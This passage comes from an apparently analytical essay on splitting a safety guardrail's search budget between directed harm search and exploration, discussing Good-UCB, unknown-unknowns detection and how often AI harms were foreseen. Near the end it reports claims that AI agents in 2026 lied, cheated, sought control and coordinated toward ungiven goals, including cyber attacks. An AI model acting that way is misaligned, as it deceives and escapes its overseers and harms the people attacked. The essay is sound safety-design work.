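If r is 0.5 and the budget is under 519 draws, every draw should go to directed search. Exploration is worthwhile only once the easy finds have run out.

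The split does not need to be exact. With r at 0.5, an even split leaves a loss 1% higher than the best one. Using 200 directed and 800 exploratory draws more than doubles the loss, because it leaves too many recognised dangers unfound. If review hardly ever notices anything, the split has little effect. At r = 0.05, the best split reduces the loss by less than 1% compared with no exploration.

The share of the loss that comes from unrecognised catastrophes was set at 0.1 without evidence. The next table varies this share and keeps r at 0.5.

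| Share of loss from unrecognised catastrophes | Directed draws | Exploratory draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 781 | 219 |
| 0.1 | 563 | 437 |
| 0.3 | 440 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 363 | 637 |

The model undervalues exploration because it assumes that directed search will eventually find every recognised catastrophe, which a sampler with a missing mode won't do. Suppose that 0.05 of the total loss, half the share carried by unrecognised catastrophes, comes from recognisable catastrophes that only exploration can reach, at the same slow rate. The predicate flags these without reviewers. Even with r at 0, the best split is then about 558 directed draws to 442 exploratory ones. So exploration without review is a waste only if the directed sampler has no serious gaps.

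### Spending on review or a wider predicate

The model can also show when money is better spent on something other than draws. When r is 0.5, raising it by one percentage point reduces the loss as much as 11 extra draws would. When r is 0.05, the same increase is equivalent to 51 extra draws, so improving review helps most where review is poor. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.2 reduces the loss more than doubling the number of draws does.

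Review is expensive, though. At the earlier prices of one cent per draw and five dollars per review, all 437 exploratory draws cost less than reviewing a single hypothesis, so there is little reason to economise on exploration. The guardrail should generate many more hypotheses than people can read and put effort into choosing which ones they see.

A wider predicate can help even more. If rewriting the predicate moves half the unrecognised loss into the recognised part and r stays at 0.5, the remaining loss falls from 0.086 to 0.044. Perfect review under the old predicate would reduce it only to 0.067. Recognising a harm in advance helps more than noticing it afterwards because directed search finds recognised dangers so much faster. The comparison leaves out the harmless actions that a wider predicate would block, and assumes that somebody knows how to widen it to cover the right harms.

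### Letting the results guide the search

Nobody knows in advance how quickly each search will make discoveries, so a guardrail could adjust the split as it goes. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, developed a method for this to protect electricity grids. Grid operators may have more than 100,000 possible faults to consider and only a few minutes to simulate them. Engineers can build samplers that favour dangerous faults, but each sampler tends to find only some of them, depending on its builders' choices. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use several samplers and choose one before each draw.

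Their algorithm, Good-UCB, first draws once from each sampler. After that, it always picks the sampler i with the highest value of

Rᵢ + C × √(ln(4t) / nᵢ),

where t is the number of the current draw and nᵢ is how often the algorithm has used sampler i. Rᵢ is a Good–Turing estimate, the number of interesting items that sampler i has found once and no other sampler has found, divided by nᵢ. The second term is a bonus for samplers with few draws, whose estimates are less certain. C sets the size of the bonus.

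For example, suppose that a directed search has made 600 draws and found nine such singletons, and that an explorer has made 200 draws and found two. The estimates are 1.5% and 1.0%. With C at 0.1, the bonuses are 1.2 and 2.0 percentage points, which bring the totals to 2.7% and 3.0%, so the explorer gets the next draw. If the explorer's next draws find nothing new, its estimate and bonus both fall, and the next draw goes to the directed search.

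Bubeck and colleagues compare Good-UCB with an ideal strategy that knows the true missing mass of every sampler and always picks the largest. With K samplers and t draws, Good-UCB finds on average at most

17√(Kt ln t) + 20√(Kt) + K + K ln(t/K)

fewer items than the ideal strategy. For two samplers and 1,000 draws this is about 2,900 items, more than anyone could find in 1,000 draws, so the guarantee is empty. It begins to mean something at a little over 10,000 draws. A second guarantee concerns speed. With high probability, Good-UCB gets the undiscovered part of every sampler below a target almost as soon as an all-knowing strategy would reach a slightly lower target.

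The first guarantee also needs a C of about 4.2. With that value, the bonuses in the example above would be nearly 50 and more than 80 percentage points, so the singletons would hardly affect the choice. Bubeck and colleagues used values between 0.02 and 0.5 in their simulations, and Good-UCB clearly beat taking equal turns. They also derived formulas for very large sets of items. If seven samplers contain shares of interesting items that run from 51.2% down to 0.8%, each half the one before, the formulas imply that Good-UCB gets the undiscovered share below 0.4% in every sampler with at most four sevenths of the draws that equal turns would need.

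Both guarantees assume that no two samplers can find the same interesting item. Without this assumption, even the ideal strategy can find fewer items than another strategy would. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three samplers always produces item A. The second produces A or B with probability 40% each, and the third produces A or C with probability 40% each. With two draws, the ideal strategy uses the first sampler first and discovers 1.4 items on average. Using the second and third samplers instead would discover 1.44. Harm-directed search and exploration would also violate the assumption, since both can find poisoning.

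For catastrophes, the greater difficulty is deciding which items are interesting. If the harm predicate is used to decide, an unrecognised catastrophe never counts as a find. The explorer's estimate then falls toward zero, and the algorithm gradually moves its draws to the directed search because the predicate doesn't detect what the explorer has found. If reviewers decide, the estimate reflects both how much the explorer has left to generate and how often reviewers notice it, as the rule of equal gains requires. But Good-UCB counts all finds equally, so a designer would have to weight each one by the catastrophe's severity and probability.

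*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar approach to finding classifiers' confident mistakes. In one test, a classifier had learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and non-black cats, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The method first groups pictures with similar features and confidence scores. It then chooses the next group to sample from, favouring groups that have yielded many mistakes or that it has seldom tried, and asks a person for the correct label.

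Lakkaraju and colleagues let the method check 20% of the pictures. It did better than checking at random, checking the pictures on which the classifier was least confident, or checking those least like the training data, which is a form of diversity-seeking. The method soon moved away from white cats, which the classifier got right, and kept checking the white and brown dogs.

This works only if mistakes cluster and the features can describe the clusters. Otherwise, Lakkaraju and colleagues say, no method would do better than blind search. Their algorithm also gets the same reward for finding the hundredth white dog as for the first, whereas Good-UCB is rewarded only for finding something new. As in *Beat the Machine*, people already knew what counted as a mistake.

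### A share that nobody can measure

One objection to the budget model is that nobody can estimate the weight of unrecognised catastrophes. Harms that nobody recognises leave no record to count, so there is no basis for choosing 0.1 over 0.001 or 0.5. Li and colleagues concede that their own method has a related problem, because no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in any sample could do unlimited harm.

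A designer still has to choose a split, and refusing to choose usually means giving exploration nothing. One option is to reserve a minimum share for exploration, such as 20%, regardless of the estimates. In the model with r at 0.5, reserving 200 of the 1,000 draws reduces the unrecognised loss by 0.009 and adds less than 0.0003 to the recognised loss. This rule is simple and prevents an adaptive method from dropping exploration after a run of bad luck. But the 20% is arbitrary, and it does more harm than good when the budget is small. With only 200 draws, reserving 40 adds 0.06 to the recognised loss and reduces the unrecognised loss by 0.002. A sensible version would apply the minimum only after directed search had made most of its easy finds.

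Another option is to choose the split with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a split does than the best split for the true share. If the share could be anything from 1% to 50% and r is 0.5, this gives about 477 directed to 523 exploratory, and the loss is never more than 0.007 above the best possible. This method needs no probabilities for the share, but somebody has to set the range, and the result depends on the ends of that range. Raising the upper end to 90% changes the split to about 360 directed and 640 exploratory, even if hardly anyone believes the share is that high.

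The designer could also put a prior over the share. Giving 1%, 10% and 50% a third of the probability each produces a split of about 487 to 513. The loss in this model is linear in the share, so a single decision depends only on the prior's average, about 20%, and not on how uncertain the designer is. That uncertainty does matter if the guardrail can learn, because an early batch of exploration and review may show which of the three figures is closest. But the prior rests on opinion, and its average depends mostly on the probability given to the highest figure. It also assigns a number to the kind of catch-all that Shimony thought should have none.

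In this model, all these splits leave a similar loss unless the true share is extreme. When the share is 10%, the splits from the regret rule and the prior leave a loss within about 3% of the lowest possible. Not knowing the share therefore does less harm than it seems, provided that review works. If r is close to zero, the choice of rule makes little difference.

### How often people foresaw the harm

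Whether people predicted the harms AI has caused so far provides some evidence on the share. In an October 2026 essay for the news site Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio wrote that leading models were causing new and amplified harms every week, and that AI researchers had predicted most of them years or even decades before.

If he is right, the share of unforeseen harms is below half and perhaps much lower. But he gives no count, and he is urging researchers to take such warnings seriously. People are also more likely to notice a harm that somebody has described in advance, so predicted harms are probably overrepresented in the record. "Most" refers to the number of harms, while the budget model depends on the share of the loss that unforeseen harms cause, and one unforeseen catastrophe could cause more loss than a hundred predicted incidents.

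It is also unclear what counts as a prediction. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, attributes that year's incidents to how developers train agents. Trial-and-error training rewards reaching goals, and staying in operation or gaining control helps with almost any goal. To anticipate what more capable agents will do, he suggests asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This takes little effort and could generate hypotheses about dangers that no list mentions. But he wrote the post after the incidents, when it was easier to see which general principle applied. Knowing that agents may seek control is also much less specific than knowing which systems they will break into.

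A prediction helps only if it reaches the people who decide. Bengio admits in the October essay that he long played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the technology was unsafe. A guardrail built on his views at that time might have missed harms that others in his field had already described.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers and organisations have described, gives a rough idea of how much a single source leaves out. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts these risks into domains and subdomains. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, said the database held more than 700 risks from 43 earlier frameworks at its launch. The average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains and the most comprehensive covered 70%, according to figures from Slattery quoted in the news article *MIT researchers release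 a repository of AI risks* (2024).

The updates since then show how often new kinds of risk appear, with roughly a thousand additional risks leading to one new subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes a major revision that might add or remove categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025. The team added the subdomain that year, for risks from many AI systems interacting. *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the database had grown to more than 1,700 risks by December 2025, about 200 of them new in that version.

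This suggests that people who write about AI risk now mostly add detail to kinds of harm that others have already described. But the figure has the same limits as the Good–Turing estimate. It describes what people publish, it would be much higher with narrower subdomains, and the team may have fitted some unfamiliar risks into existing ones. The one added subdomain also turned out to matter. According to Bengio's September post, AI agents coordinated in 2026 toward goals nobody had given them, including cyber attacks. Researchers had foreseen harm of that kind, but a predicate based on the original 23 subdomains would have had no separate category for it.

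The share of unrecognised harms therefore depends on whose knowledge goes into the predicate. If all subdomains carried equal loss, a predicate built from the average framework would leave 66% of it unrecognised, and one built from the best framework 30%. A predicate built from everything researchers have published may leave far less. A designer who starts from a single framework can close most of that gap by reading the others, which takes much less work than rediscovering their contents through exploration and review.
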